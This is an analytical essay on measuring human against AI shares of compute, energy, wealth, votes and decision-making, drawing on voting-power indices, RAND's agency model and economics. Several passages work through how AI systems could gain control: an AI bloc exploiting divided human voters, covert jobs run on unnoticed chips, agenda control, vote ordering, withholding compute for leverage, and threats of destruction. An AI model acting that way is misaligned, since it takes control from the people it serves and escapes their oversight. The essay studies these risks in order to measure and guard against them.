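| 10¹⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.75% | 2031 |
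| 10¹⁷ | 8.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.008% | 2036 |

AI's share varies more than 5,000-fold across Carlsmith's range. The uncertainty about the number of chips is small by comparison. With 44 million H100-equivalents, the three figures would be 52%, 1.1% and 0.011%. But exponential growth makes even a very large disagreement less important in practice. If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will grow tenfold about every 2.4 years, so people at opposite ends of the range disagree by only about ten years on when chips overtake brains.

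Numerical precision also matters more when comparing chips with brains than when comparing chips with each other. If we count 16-bit operations, nearly every chip's speed falls by about half, so the shares among chip holders hardly change. But nobody has assigned a bit precision to the brain's operations. If Carlsmith's figure stays the same while the chips' total halves, AI's share in the first row falls from 43% to 27%.

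Another approach is to count minds. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models, which would make them about 20% of all humans and agents combined. The same chips would support far fewer agents if each ran a large model, so this share depends on which models AI companies choose to run, and they can change that from one day to the next.

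The sum that includes brains has more serious limits than its wide range. Carlsmith estimated what a computer would need to match a brain if someone wrote the right software, while the chip figure is a rated maximum, whatever software people run. Better software could let the same chips do much more without changing the total. Most of what a brain does, such as controlling movement and making sense of what the eyes see, also has little to do with influence over the future. The sum counts every person as 10¹⁵, whether a toddler, a prisoner or a president. It also leaves out who directs the chips, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats as a separate matter from who owns them.

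### Data centres against electricity, fuel and food

Energy has an agreed physical unit, but a share of it still depends on which total is used. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The table compares this with four rounded totals. The food rows assume that a person uses about 100 watts, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day, which is about 7,200 TWh a year for 8.2 billion people.

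| Total | TWh a year | Data centres' part |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity | 32,000 | 1.5% |
| All primary energy, including fuel for heating and transport | 175,000 | 0.3% |
| Data centres plus human food | 7,700 | 6% |
| Data centres plus the fifth of food energy that brains use | 1,900 | 25% |

None of these percentages is exactly AI's share. Data centres also handle email, video and banking, so AI uses only part of the 485 TWh. Adding up the power ratings of AI chips would exclude those other uses but also miss much of AI's own consumption. Epoch AI says an AI data centre typically draws about twice the combined power rating of its chips, because the servers, networks and cooling around them also use power.

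The 0.3% also compares electricity with fuel. A coal or gas power station typically burns around 2.5 units of fuel for each unit of electricity. If all the data centres' electricity came from such stations, generating it would take about 1,200 TWh of fuel, or 0.7% of primary energy.

Measuring humanity's energy by food has a similar weakness to measuring its compute by brains. People two centuries ago ate roughly as much as people do now, but they could do far less because they had no power stations. Electricity is a better guide to what AI could do next. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power draw of AI compute at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. The stock of AI chips would have to grow about 130-fold to match all human brains, at 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain. If AI now draws 30 gigawatts and chips became no more efficient, that would take 3,900 gigawatts, slightly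 more than the world's average electricity output. So the date of 2031 in the earlier table depends on chips becoming much more efficient.

### What a better definition would settle

Many of these disagreements would disappear if people stated their units in full. If someone asks for the peak 8-bit operations per second of all dedicated AI chips delivered by mid-2026, counting each package once, there is little left to dispute except the facts. Other purposes need other units. Agent capacity is suited to estimating how much work AI systems could take over from office staff, and electricity to judging how much strain they put on a power grid.

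A definition would not remove the factual disagreements. Epoch AI would still have to guess at Huawei's sales, and fuller disclosure by chip makers would help more than a new unit. A definition also would not narrow Carlsmith's range, which reflects how little anyone knows about which details of brain activity matter for what a brain can do.

Whether brains belong in the total is partly a question of values, because it depends on what people want to protect by measuring the share. Leaving them out would be arbitrary in a study of how much thinking of any kind goes on in the world. But a share that includes them is a poor measure of whether humans have lost influence. If AI systems took over every government and company tomorrow and left everyone alive, humans would still have more than 99% of the world's compute, assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain.

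The argument that humans can match AI by copying its strategy suggests a narrower rule, which counts brains only to the extent that people can use them to do what AI systems do with chips. The number of chips equivalent to one brain then depends on the task. At chess, all 8.2 billion human brains count for less than one phone with a good chess program. In a trial that legally requires twelve human jurors, no number of chips can replace one juror.

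## Why owning resources or votes differs from making the decisions

Turning a count of the world's AI chips into a human share requires a rule for which chips to credit to humans. The rule can credit each chip to its *legal owner*, its *beneficiary* (whoever receives the income or the results of its work), or its *director* (whoever decides what it runs).

A carpenter who owns a saw usually also decides how to use it and benefits from the work, but these roles are often separate for AI chips. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company owns and operates the Colossus and Colossus II data centres, which together supply about one gigawatt of computing power. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that SpaceX has a contract to sell compute to the AI company Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. That comes to $15 billion a year,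 or 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. SpaceX owns the hardware and its shareholders benefit from the payments, while Anthropic decides what to run and benefits from the results.

Everyone in that arrangement is a person or a human institution, so humans get full credit under all three rules. The rules disagree once an AI system chooses some of the work. Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips. People choose the jobs on 600 of them. An AI system chooses the jobs on another 300, within a budget that people set and could cut. It also chooses the jobs on the last 100, and nobody at the company knows about those jobs. The chips earn $100 million a year. The company pays $80 million of that to its shareholders and lets the AI system choose how to reinvest the other $20 million.

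| Rule | Human share | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | 100% | Very little, as long as people own the company |
| Beneficiary | 80% or 100% | Whether reinvested profits count as a benefit to shareholders |
| Director | 60% or 90% | Whether people direct a chip when they could stop its work but did not choose it |

The top row also describes the whole world today. No country's law lets an AI system own property, so people, companies and governments own essentially every AI chip. Humanity's share of compute, counted by owner, is therefore easy to measure but nearly useless as a warning. It would stay near 100% until legislators changed the law, regardless of what AI systems were doing with the chips.

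The share of compute that people direct depends on how much they have delegated, and measuring that requires a unit for decisions. If someone asks an AI system to find a better battery and it picks 10,000 simulations to run, the person has made one choice out of 10,001. That is about 0.01% of the choices, but the person set the only goal, so counting goals would give them 100%. A fair figure would depend on how much the request determined the result. If several hundred different batteries would have satisfied the person equally, the AI system decided a good deal by selecting one.

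Christiano touched on the difference between benefiting from a company and directing it when he gave an example of what people should ask of an AI, which was to earn money while keeping the user "in control of that company and its profits". An AI could deliver the profits without keeping the user in control, and Christiano accepted that users may be unable to tell whether they are in control. He also worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If they handed over only the management of those resources, humanity's share of wealth would not change.

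### Ownership without control in companies

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar separation for almost a century. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described an American economy in which the 200 largest corporations held much of industry. Shareholders owned these corporations, but managers ran them with little interference.

The law gave shareholders the votes to stop managers from controlling the company. But a typical shareholder owned a tiny part of it, and studying its affairs would have taken time and almost certainly changed nothing. Berle and Means observed that small shareholders tended either to ignore the ballot or to sign their votes over to the management. This let managers stay in charge while owning very little of the company.

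Berle and Means contrasted shareholders with the owner of a horse, who has to feed it and can decide where it goes. Shareholders had no such duties or say, and each had become "merely recipient of the wages of capital". Berle and Means concluded that whether the people in control would run a company for its owners depends on how far the two groups' interests coincide, and on what outside checks exist when they don't.

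A defender of the modern company can reply that the arrangement has worked rather well, and that shareholders never lost anything they wanted to keep. Shareholders have received large returns for decades without running the companies. They can sell their shares, courts can punish managers who steal, and a buyer who thinks the managers are incompetent can take over the company and replace them.

The reply is fair for companies with human managers, but some of these protections would weaken if AI systems managed them. Selling shares in a badly run company helps only if another company has better managers. If the same few AI models ran every large company, shareholders who switched companies would still get the same kind of manager. The 1932 case also differs because shareholders lost control to other people, so the human share by director stayed at 100%.

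Some companies separate ownership from votes on purpose. Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has 61% of the votes with about 13% of the shares, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network. He owns almost all of a special class of shares that carry ten votes each. Out of every 100 Meta shares, his 13 carry about 130 votes and the other 87 carry 87, which gives him roughly 60% of the total.

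SpaceX has the same ten-to-one structure, although sources disagree about the size of Elon Musk's stake. Investors who objected to the structure put his stake at 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, according to Fortune (2026). The holdings by class that investingLive (2026) took from the company's May filing imply that he owns about half of all shares, with 85.1% of the votes. In June, SpaceX expected him to have 82.4% of the votes after the offering. These differences hardly affect his control of the company. As the investors pointed out, only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman. He holds most of those shares, so he can't be removed from either job without his consent.

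Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes likewise gives him all the power in any decision that needs a simple majority. The other shareholders own 87% of the company but cast 39% of the votes, so they lose even if they all vote against him.

### How to measure the power of a vote

Game theorists measure voting power by how often a voter can change the outcome. To calculate the *Banzhaf index*, they list every possible group with enough votes to win. A member has a "swing" in a group if the group would lose without that member. Each member's index is their share of all the swings. Lionel Penrose had the idea in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965.

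The *Shapley–Shubik index*, from 1954, is instead based on members joining a group one at a time, in a random order. The member who brings the group up to the required number of votes is pivotal. A member's index is the proportion of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

Suppose an AI-run bloc has 40 votes in an assembly, four human blocs have 15 each, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The AI bloc can pass a proposal with the support of any one human bloc, because together they have 55 votes. The human blocs have 60 votes in total, but they can pass a proposal without the AI bloc only if all four agree, because three of them have only 45.

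To get the Banzhaf index, we count swings:

- The AI bloc has a swing when one, two or three human blocs join it. There are 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 such groups.
- Each human bloc has a swing in two groups: the pair it forms with the AI bloc, and the group of all four human blocs. That makes 8 human swings.

Humans therefore have 8 of the 22 swings, or 36%. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the AI bloc is equally likely to join in any of the five positions. It is pivotal if it joins second, third or fourth, so its index is 60% and the humans' is 40%. Humans have 60% of the votes but a minority of the power on either index.

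The AI bloc does so well because it wins every question on which the human blocs disagree. When they disagree, each side has at least one human bloc, so whichever side the AI bloc joins has at least 55 votes. When all four human blocs agree, the AI bloc can't change the result. If every bloc voted by coin flip, the human blocs would disagree on 14 out of 16 questions on average.

This relates to another of Christiano's worries, that AI systems may coordinate with each other better than humans do. Humans hold 60% of the votes in every row of the next table, and only the grouping changes.

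| How the votes are grouped | Human share, Banzhaf | Human share, Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI blocs of 10, four human blocs of 15 | 63% | 63% |
| One AI bloc of 40, four human blocs of 15 | 36% | 40% |
| Two human blocs merge | 50% | 50% |
| Three human blocs merge | 67% | 67% |
| All four human blocs merge | 100% | 100% |

By uniting, the AI systems cut the humans' power from 63% to 40% or less without gaining any votes. Humans can undo this by uniting too, even partially. Once three human blocs merge, they have 45 votes, about as many as the AI bloc, and the humans' share of power rises above 60% again. The same pattern appears in Taylor's theorem, where a majority needs only as much coordination as its opponent has.

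Such an alliance could be hard to hold together, though. To win without the AI bloc, humans need all four of their blocs, while the AI bloc needs only one of them. If the four human blocs split a gain of 100 equally, each would get 25. The AI bloc could offer any one of them 30 to switch sides and keep 70 for itself.

### Luxembourg's vote

A member can even have a vote that never changes the outcome. The standard example is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, from 1958 to 1972. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

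Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes. Every other country had an even number of votes, so no group of them could total 11. Luxembourg had 6% of the votes but an index of zero under both methods.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (Alexander Mayer, 2018) shows that this well-known story is incomplete. Twelve votes were enough when the Council voted on a proposal from the European Commission, but some other decisions also needed the support of at least four of the six countries. Luxembourg could make a difference to those decisions only when Germany, France and Italy agreed and Belgium and the Netherlands were both opposed, because the three large countries then had the 12 votes but needed a fourth country.

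Mayer also considers what happens if the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg agree on a position among themselves by majority and then cast their five votes together. Luxembourg can then decide which way all five votes go when its two partners disagree. Its Shapley–Shubik index rises from zero to 10%, while its partners' indexes each fall from 15% to 10%. The bloc therefore shifts power to Luxembourg from its partners without changing the three countries' combined power.

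Luxembourg also had influence that no index of votes could measure. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the two sides talking and proposed the compromise that ended the crisis. That compromise gave every country an informal veto over matters of vital national interest. A low voting index is therefore weak evidence that a member has little influence, and an AI system with no votes might still have a great deal of influence.

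### When the two indexes disagree

The indexes produced similar results for the assembly of five blocs, but they can differ greatly in a large electorate. Suppose a million people have one vote each and an AI system has 5,000 votes, about 0.5% of the total.

Suppose a million people have one vote each and an AI system has 5,000. The Banzhaf index treats each person's vote as an independent coin flip. In a million flips, one side rarely leads by more than 2,000, so the AI system's votes would settle almost every question. Humans would have 99.5% of the votes but only about 0.3% of the Banzhaf power.

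The Shapley–Shubik index assumes the AI system is equally likely to join at any place in the order. The AI system is pivotal only if it falls within a stretch of 5,000 places out of about a million. Humans therefore have 99.5% of the power on this index.

The two figures differ because the indices make different assumptions about how people's opinions are related. Real voters read the same news and live through the same recessions, so their opinions move together and a million of them seldom split almost exactly in half. The Shapley–Shubik figure is therefore much closer to the truth for a mass election. The Banzhaf figure is still useful as a warning that a small bloc that always votes together could decide a very close election.

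Shared opinions matter in small assemblies too. If the four human blocs in the earlier example agreed on nine questions out of ten, they would decide those nine however the AI bloc voted. The figures of 36% and 40% are based on the voting rules without considering what the members want, so they are more useful for designing an assembly than for describing what happens in it.

### Counting decisive coalitions

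The RAND model of human agency by Moon and Boudreaux uses similar mathematics for decisions of any kind, including those made without a formal vote. It builds on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any member would stop it from being decisive. The model measures how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

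Moon and Boudreaux also distinguish three ways human agency can erode. In *disenfranchisement*, fewer humans take part in a decision. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In *agenda control*, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

A bank's loan committee shows how each route changes the metrics. At first, five people decide by majority, so any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such coalitions. The table uses the number of minimal coalitions as a simple stand-in for their distribution.

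| Change to the committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Human part of the membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: five people vote | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| Two people leave and nobody replaces them | 3 | 2 | 100% |
| AI systems replace two of the people | 10 | 3 | 60% |
| An AI system chooses which applications the five people see | 10 | 3 | 100% |

Disenfranchisement reduces the number and size of the coalitions but leaves them entirely human, while AI enfranchisement lowers their human share without changing their number or size. Measuring only the coalitions' number and size, or only their human share, would miss one of these changes, which is a good reason to use several metrics.

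Agenda control doesn't appear in the table, because the AI system has no seat on the committee. To include it, we have to treat the screening as part of the decision. Approving a loan then requires three people and the AI system, so each minimal coalition has four members, 75% of them human. The AI system alone can refuse a loan by leaving the application out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle route, because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

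An AI system can also control the outcome without hiding anything. Suppose three people have money for one project. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- First person: road, school, clinic
- Second person: school, clinic, road
- Third person: clinic, road, school

By two votes to one, the road beats the school, the school beats the clinic, and the clinic beats the road. An AI system that chooses the order of the votes can get the road selected by putting the school against the clinic first. The school wins and then loses to the road. A different order would have selected the school or the clinic, so the AI system determines the outcome even though people cast every vote.

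The people could look ahead and vote for the clinic in the first round because they know it would go on to beat the road. But an AI system that expected this could put the road against the clinic first. The third person then sees that the clinic would lose to the school in the final, and votes for the road to keep the school from winning. The road wins both rounds. In this example, foresight changes the order the AI system needs but not the result it can get.

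### The end state in the RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Organisations could monitor how far they are from it. Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might not be able to leave that state. AI systems would be in control and would have to agree to hand power back. People might have lost the skills to take over. Removing AI systems from the many institutions that depended on them would also be costly and complicated.

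These reasons apply when the single coalition includes AI systems, which the formal condition does not require. For ordinary shareholder votes at Meta, the only minimal decisive coalition is Zuckerberg. A committee that requires unanimity also has only one, the whole committee, but every member has a veto. So whether the end state indicates lost human agency depends on the coalition's size and membership.

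The report recommends that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as military applications and critical infrastructure. The assembly of five blocs shows that the minimum would have to be more than one. Every winning coalition there already includes a human bloc, because the AI bloc can't win alone, yet the AI bloc still gets its way whenever the human blocs disagree. A required human has real power only if no other human could easily replace them in the coalition.

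### Why counts of delegated work don't measure lost decisions

Measuring coalitions takes detailed knowledge of how an institution works, whereas AI's share of the work is easier to count. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that tracks signs of gradual disempowerment, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government. An indicator might be the share of a company's code that AI writes, or the share of loan applications that it processes. These indicators measure how much work people have handed over and how quickly, which helps predict where decisions might move next.

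Shares of resources or votes don't measure who is making the decisions. Programmers handed over nearly all of the writing of machine instructions decades ago, when they began to use compilers, which translate a more readable programming language into instructions for the chip. This gave programmers more control, because they could make a computer do much more of what they wanted, even though humans lost almost their entire share by a count of instructions written. Boudreaux similarly told RAND that AI had in many ways increased his own agency, since he can now build apps and simulations that he never expected to be able to make.

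Unlike a compiler, which does the same thing every time and doesn't choose what a program is for, an AI system that writes code from a short description has to fill in many details. Some of them may be consequential, such as who can see a customer's data. The share of code that AI writes would be the same whether engineers had specified those details or had never thought about them.

Two companies might each have AI write 90% of their code. At the first, engineers decide what each program should do, test the results and send back a fifth of them. At the second, engineers approve each change within seconds, and nobody can explain how the main product works. People at the second company have lost control of many more decisions, even though the share of code written by AI is the same at both.

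Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions an AI system handles. He stresses trends over time because each act of delegation may be reasonable even when thousands of them together leave no human deciding anything.

The override rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers judge recommendations. Suppose they reject 10 out of 1,000. They did a perfect job if those 10 were the only bad ones, but if 200 were bad, they let at least 190 through. One way to find out is to mix in 50 deliberately faulty recommendations. Reviewers who catch 45 are exercising judgement, while those who catch two are rubber-stamping. This test works best for errors that someone thought of in advance, and it can miss other weaknesses, such as staff who notice a problem but stay silent for fear of being held liable.

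Catching errors also differs from steering. A bank might catch every faulty loan recommendation and still follow a lending policy that its directors never chose. To test whether they steer lending, the directors could ask for a change, such as more loans to small businesses, and see whether lending shifts. If it stays the same whatever they ask for, they aren't steering it, even if they formally approve every decision.

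People would be worse off if they kept too many decisions. In his exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the user's goals and plans for them. The gap would be larger if unaligned AI systems were around to exploit the mistakes. A high override rate may therefore mean that people have control but use it badly. But *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that AI systems that follow their users' intentions can still reduce human agency, by increasingly shaping what people choose, and that developers should therefore make preserving agency a separate goal. Override rates cannot settle whether people should mind getting what they want without deciding it, because that is a question of values.

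A better sign of loss is whether people could resume making the decisions they have handed over. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* argues that humanity starts with all the power and, to lose, must first give some up irreversibly. By that standard, a company that delegates its accounts to an AI system has lost nothing yet if its staff could take the work back next month. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess their ability to do this, which they say depends on keeping human expertise and institutional knowledge.

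A hospital could get direct evidence of how much control it retains by switching off its scheduling system for a day and seeing whether the staff can still assign beds and operating rooms. If they managed it last year and fail this year, the hospital has lost some control, even if the AI system did the same share of the scheduling in both years. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing what they call agency audits, which would assess how new AI models affect human decision-making when organisations deploy them. Existing evaluations of new models cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not this effect.

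## Why a cheap resource can matter more than its price share suggests

A hospital that switches off its scheduling system for a day learns what the whole system is worth to it, which economists call total value. The software's price reflects marginal value, which is what one more copy is worth to a buyer. Water is the classic example of the difference. An extra litre costs almost nothing where the taps work, but a city without any water would empty within days.

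Prices reflect marginal value, so a wealth share can make an abundant resource look unimportant even if everything else depends on it.

### Compute and capital as complements

Two resources are complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other, so that a shortage of one limits what the other can do. A simple formula for output with this property is

Y = 2LC / (L + C)

where L is conventional capital and C is compute. With the totals from the earlier example, 100 units of conventional capital and 1,000 of compute, output is about 182.

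In a competitive market, a resource earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Here, one more unit of conventional capital would add 1.65, and one more unit of compute would add 0.0165. Compute is therefore worth a hundredth as much per unit, which matches its current price in the earlier example. All the compute earns 16.5, or 9% of output, and conventional capital earns the other 91%.

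A 90% cut in compute, to 100 units, lowers output to 2 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 100, a fall of 45%. Multiplying the cut by compute's 9% income share gives an estimate of only about 8%. Losing all the compute would stop production.

The income share understates how much compute matters because compute becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. When only 100 units are left, one more adds 0.5 to output, 30 times as much as it would have added originally, and compute's share of income rises to half. Extra compute would add little to the original output, however. Ten times the original amount would raise output by only 9%, and no amount could raise it above 200, because there is too little conventional capital to go with it.

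Losing all the conventional capital would also stop production. Each resource's total value is therefore 100% of output. The two add up to 200%, so total values can't replace price shares if the shares must add up to 100%.

### Hulten's theorem and the oil shocks

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that prices correctly measure the effects of small changes in an efficient economy. If an industry's productivity changes slightly, total output changes by that amount multiplied by the industry's sales relative to GDP. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee 2025) gives the example of oil producers with sales equal to 2% of GDP. If they become 1% less efficient, total output falls by 0.02%, regardless of how many other industries use oil or how hard it is to replace. Every buyer pays the same price, so the price reflects what any of them would lose by having slightly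 less.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019) studied the effects of large shocks in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. They point out that a country can cope without Walmart much better than without electricity, even though Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4% of American GDP. Hulten's theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal damage because their sales are equal. In their simulation of the American economy, however, a large fall in productivity in oil and gas reduced output much more than the same fall in retail trade, which has similar sales.

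During the oil crises of the 1970s, the price of crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell to about 13% below its trend. Spending on crude was 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, and multiplying the shortfall by that share, as Hulten's theorem does, gives a 0.23% loss of world output. But by 1979 the share had risen to 7.6%. Using the average of the two shares, as the Törnqvist index does, gives a loss of 0.61%. Baqaee and Farhi admit that the 13% is debatable, but the second estimate is 2.6 times the first whatever the size of the shock.

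The same averaging works well in the compute example. Hulten's theorem, which is about changes in logarithms, implies that a 90% cut in compute should reduce output by 19%. Using the average of compute's income shares before and after the cut (9% and 50%) gives 49%, much closer to the true 45%. But nobody knows the later share in advance, so oil's 1.8% share in 1972 could not have shown how much the world depended on it.

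### When other resources can take over

How much a shortage hurts depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily producers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. Compute starts with 9% of income in all three rows of the table.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output is proportional to | Lose 90% of compute | Lose all compute | Have ten times as much |
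|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | LC/(L + C) | −45% | −100% | +9% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | L^(10/11) × C^(1/11) | −19% | −100% | +23% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | L + 0.01C | −8% | −9% | +82% |

When the resources are perfect substitutes, the income share correctly predicts the effect of a loss of any size. The middle row uses a formula that economists use very often, in which income shares never change and the logarithmic version of Hulten's theorem is exact.

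It is unclear which row best describes compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well compute can replace researchers' thinking. One version of the model suggests that the two are substitutes, and the other suggests that they are complements.

Even among complements, the elasticity of substitution matters a great deal. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an unlimited supply of AI researchers working with a fixed amount of compute. With an elasticity of about 0.83, the researchers would speed up progress in AI software roughly 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would only double its pace if the two inputs start with equal income shares.

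The effect of withholding a resource also depends on who withholds it. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries tend to be complements, while firms within an industry are substitutes. If a cloud company with a tenth of the world's compute shut down, its customers could move to its rivals, at least in time, but if every provider shut down together, they would have no other provider to move to.

### Leverage from controlling compute

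In the earlier example, humans held 95 units of conventional capital and 50 of compute, and AI systems held 5 and 950. If everyone trades at market prices, humans earn 158 of the 182 units of output, or 87%, the same as their share of wealth.

If the two sides stopped trading, humans could produce 65.5 on their own and AI systems 9.9. Humans would lose 92 and AI systems 14, so AI systems, with 13% of the wealth, could cause more than six times the loss they would suffer. Each side would lose 58% of its income, so AI systems would have good reason not to threaten this lightly. But if the two sides bargained as blocs and split the gains from trade equally, humans would end up with 65% of output instead of 87%.

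A bloc could also use its position by withholding only part of its supply. Someone who owned all 1,000 units of compute and switched off 900 of them would triple their income, from 16.5 to 50, while total output fell by 45%. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), discussed the same possibility using plasterers, whom builders need for every house. Plasterers can raise their pay by withholding work if builders have no good substitute and buyers will pay much more rather than go without a house.

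Marshall thought plasterers also had more leverage if their pay was a small part of the cost of a house. John Hicks later corrected this, as Peirson (1988) explains in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*. A small share of the cost helps only when buyers can give up the product more easily than producers can replace the worker. So a resource doesn't give its owner leverage just by being cheap.

Leverage also depends on whether the other side has an alternative. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) studied how countries use trade and finance to pressure each other. They argue that a country controlling 95% of an essential input has far more power than one controlling 85%, because the remaining 15% gives the target another source. After 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which helps explain why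 the financial sanctions imposed from 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

The output formula gives a similar result. The next table shows what humans could produce on their own with 95 units of conventional capital and different shares of the world's compute.

| Human share of compute | Output without AI systems' resources |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18 |
| 5% | 65.5 |
| 10% | 97 |
| 50% | 160 |

Raising humanity's compute share from 1% to 10% adds 79 to what humans can produce alone, while raising it from 10% to 50% adds only 62. A fall from 50% to 10% would therefore reduce human independence less than a further fall from 10% to 1%, although the first drop looks much more alarming on a chart.

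Clayton and colleagues also find that most economic threats are weak, either because the country making them controls too little of the input or because the target can easily find a substitute. Threats also encourage other countries to build alternatives. AI systems that used their control of compute to extract concessions would give humans a reason to build and guard their own data centres.

### Threats of destruction

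A group can also gain leverage by threatening to destroy things, and it may not need to own much to do so. In one of Christiano's examples, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't copy this strategy, since it already has 99% and would bear nearly all of the loss.

If the majority gives in, it keeps 50%. If it refuses, it can expect 99% × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the minority carries out the threat. Refusing is therefore better unless p is above about 49%. But if the minority asks for only 10%, giving in is better once p exceeds 9%. A modest demand is harder to refuse, and it would still give the minority ten times its share of resources.

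This calculation makes giving in look better than it is, because it covers only one threat, and a majority known to give in would attract more. The minority would also lose its own 1% if it carried out the threat, so the majority might reasonably doubt that it would. The majority would have less reason to doubt a threat from an AI system that didn't care whether the world survived, a possibility Christiano lists separately.

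Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem is, but can imagine it being a big deal. He also points out that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy if it can stop the minority from using it. For instance, humans might keep AI systems away from laboratories that could make a dangerous virus. Humanity's share of wealth or compute wouldn't show whether they had managed this, because a laboratory costs very little compared with the world's assets.

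### What humans hold that compute needs

Owning complements to compute can also give humans more power than their share of compute suggests. In the example, humans have 5% of the compute but earn 87% of the income, because they own nearly all the conventional capital (the buildings and factories that make compute useful). If the amount of compute grew tenfold and conventional capital stayed the same, conventional capital would earn 99% of income instead of 91%.

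Land, minerals and energy could play this role in reality. In *Discussion*, a reply to a paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note that scarce materials such as rare earths may limit growth no matter how capable AI becomes. As long as courts enforce property rights, the owners of a scarce material would collect much of the gain from more compute.

Physical work could be another complement. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that physical limits restrict what better thinking can achieve. AI might write excellent teaching materials, for example, but many children would still need a teacher and a classroom. In their main simulation, wages rise at first as AI takes over intellectual tasks, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. At high levels of automation, wages fall more steeply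 if virtual products can easily replace physical goods and in-person services.

Legal authority, which neither the wealth share nor the compute share includes, can be a complement too. If a data centre can't open without a permit, the official who issues permits can block a project worth billions. As with voting power, the official has this leverage only if the developer can't get the permit from someone else.

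Governments could also reserve some jobs for people. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Lydia Nottingham discusses a scenario by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which priests and judges must be human even though AI could do their work. With enough such jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing. Nottingham relays economist Philip Trammell's objection that high wages give people an incentive to automate the work. The more these laws raised wages, the more pressure they would come under. Some jobs may stay human without a law. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since human struggle and achievement are a large part of why people watch sport.

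### What happens to work after AGI

A scarce complement is valuable only as long as nothing can replace it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what happens to workers when AI can replace all of them. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and it assumes that available compute grows without limit.

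Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. *Supplementary* work, which might include hospitality or the arts, can stay the same size while everything else grows. In the model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. People may still do some of it alongside AI, and some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

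Compute and labour then contribute to output by addition, much like the perfect substitutes in the earlier table. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount of compute needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If H is 100, labour gets half of all income when Q is also 100, 10% when Q is 900, and 1% when Q is 9,900. Total wages are 100A throughout. Labour's share approaches zero because compute keeps growing, while wages can't rise above the cost of the compute that would do the same work.

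Under the formula 2LC/(L + C), the fixed resource's share of income instead approaches 100% as compute grows. Which result holds depends on whether compute can eventually replace the fixed resource. People who expect humans to keep their influence because AI needs them must therefore explain why AI will go on needing them.

Once the additive formula holds, labour's income share also measures how much the economy depends on workers. If all workers stopped working when their share was 1%, output would fall by 1%. Restrepo contrasts this with today, when the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped.

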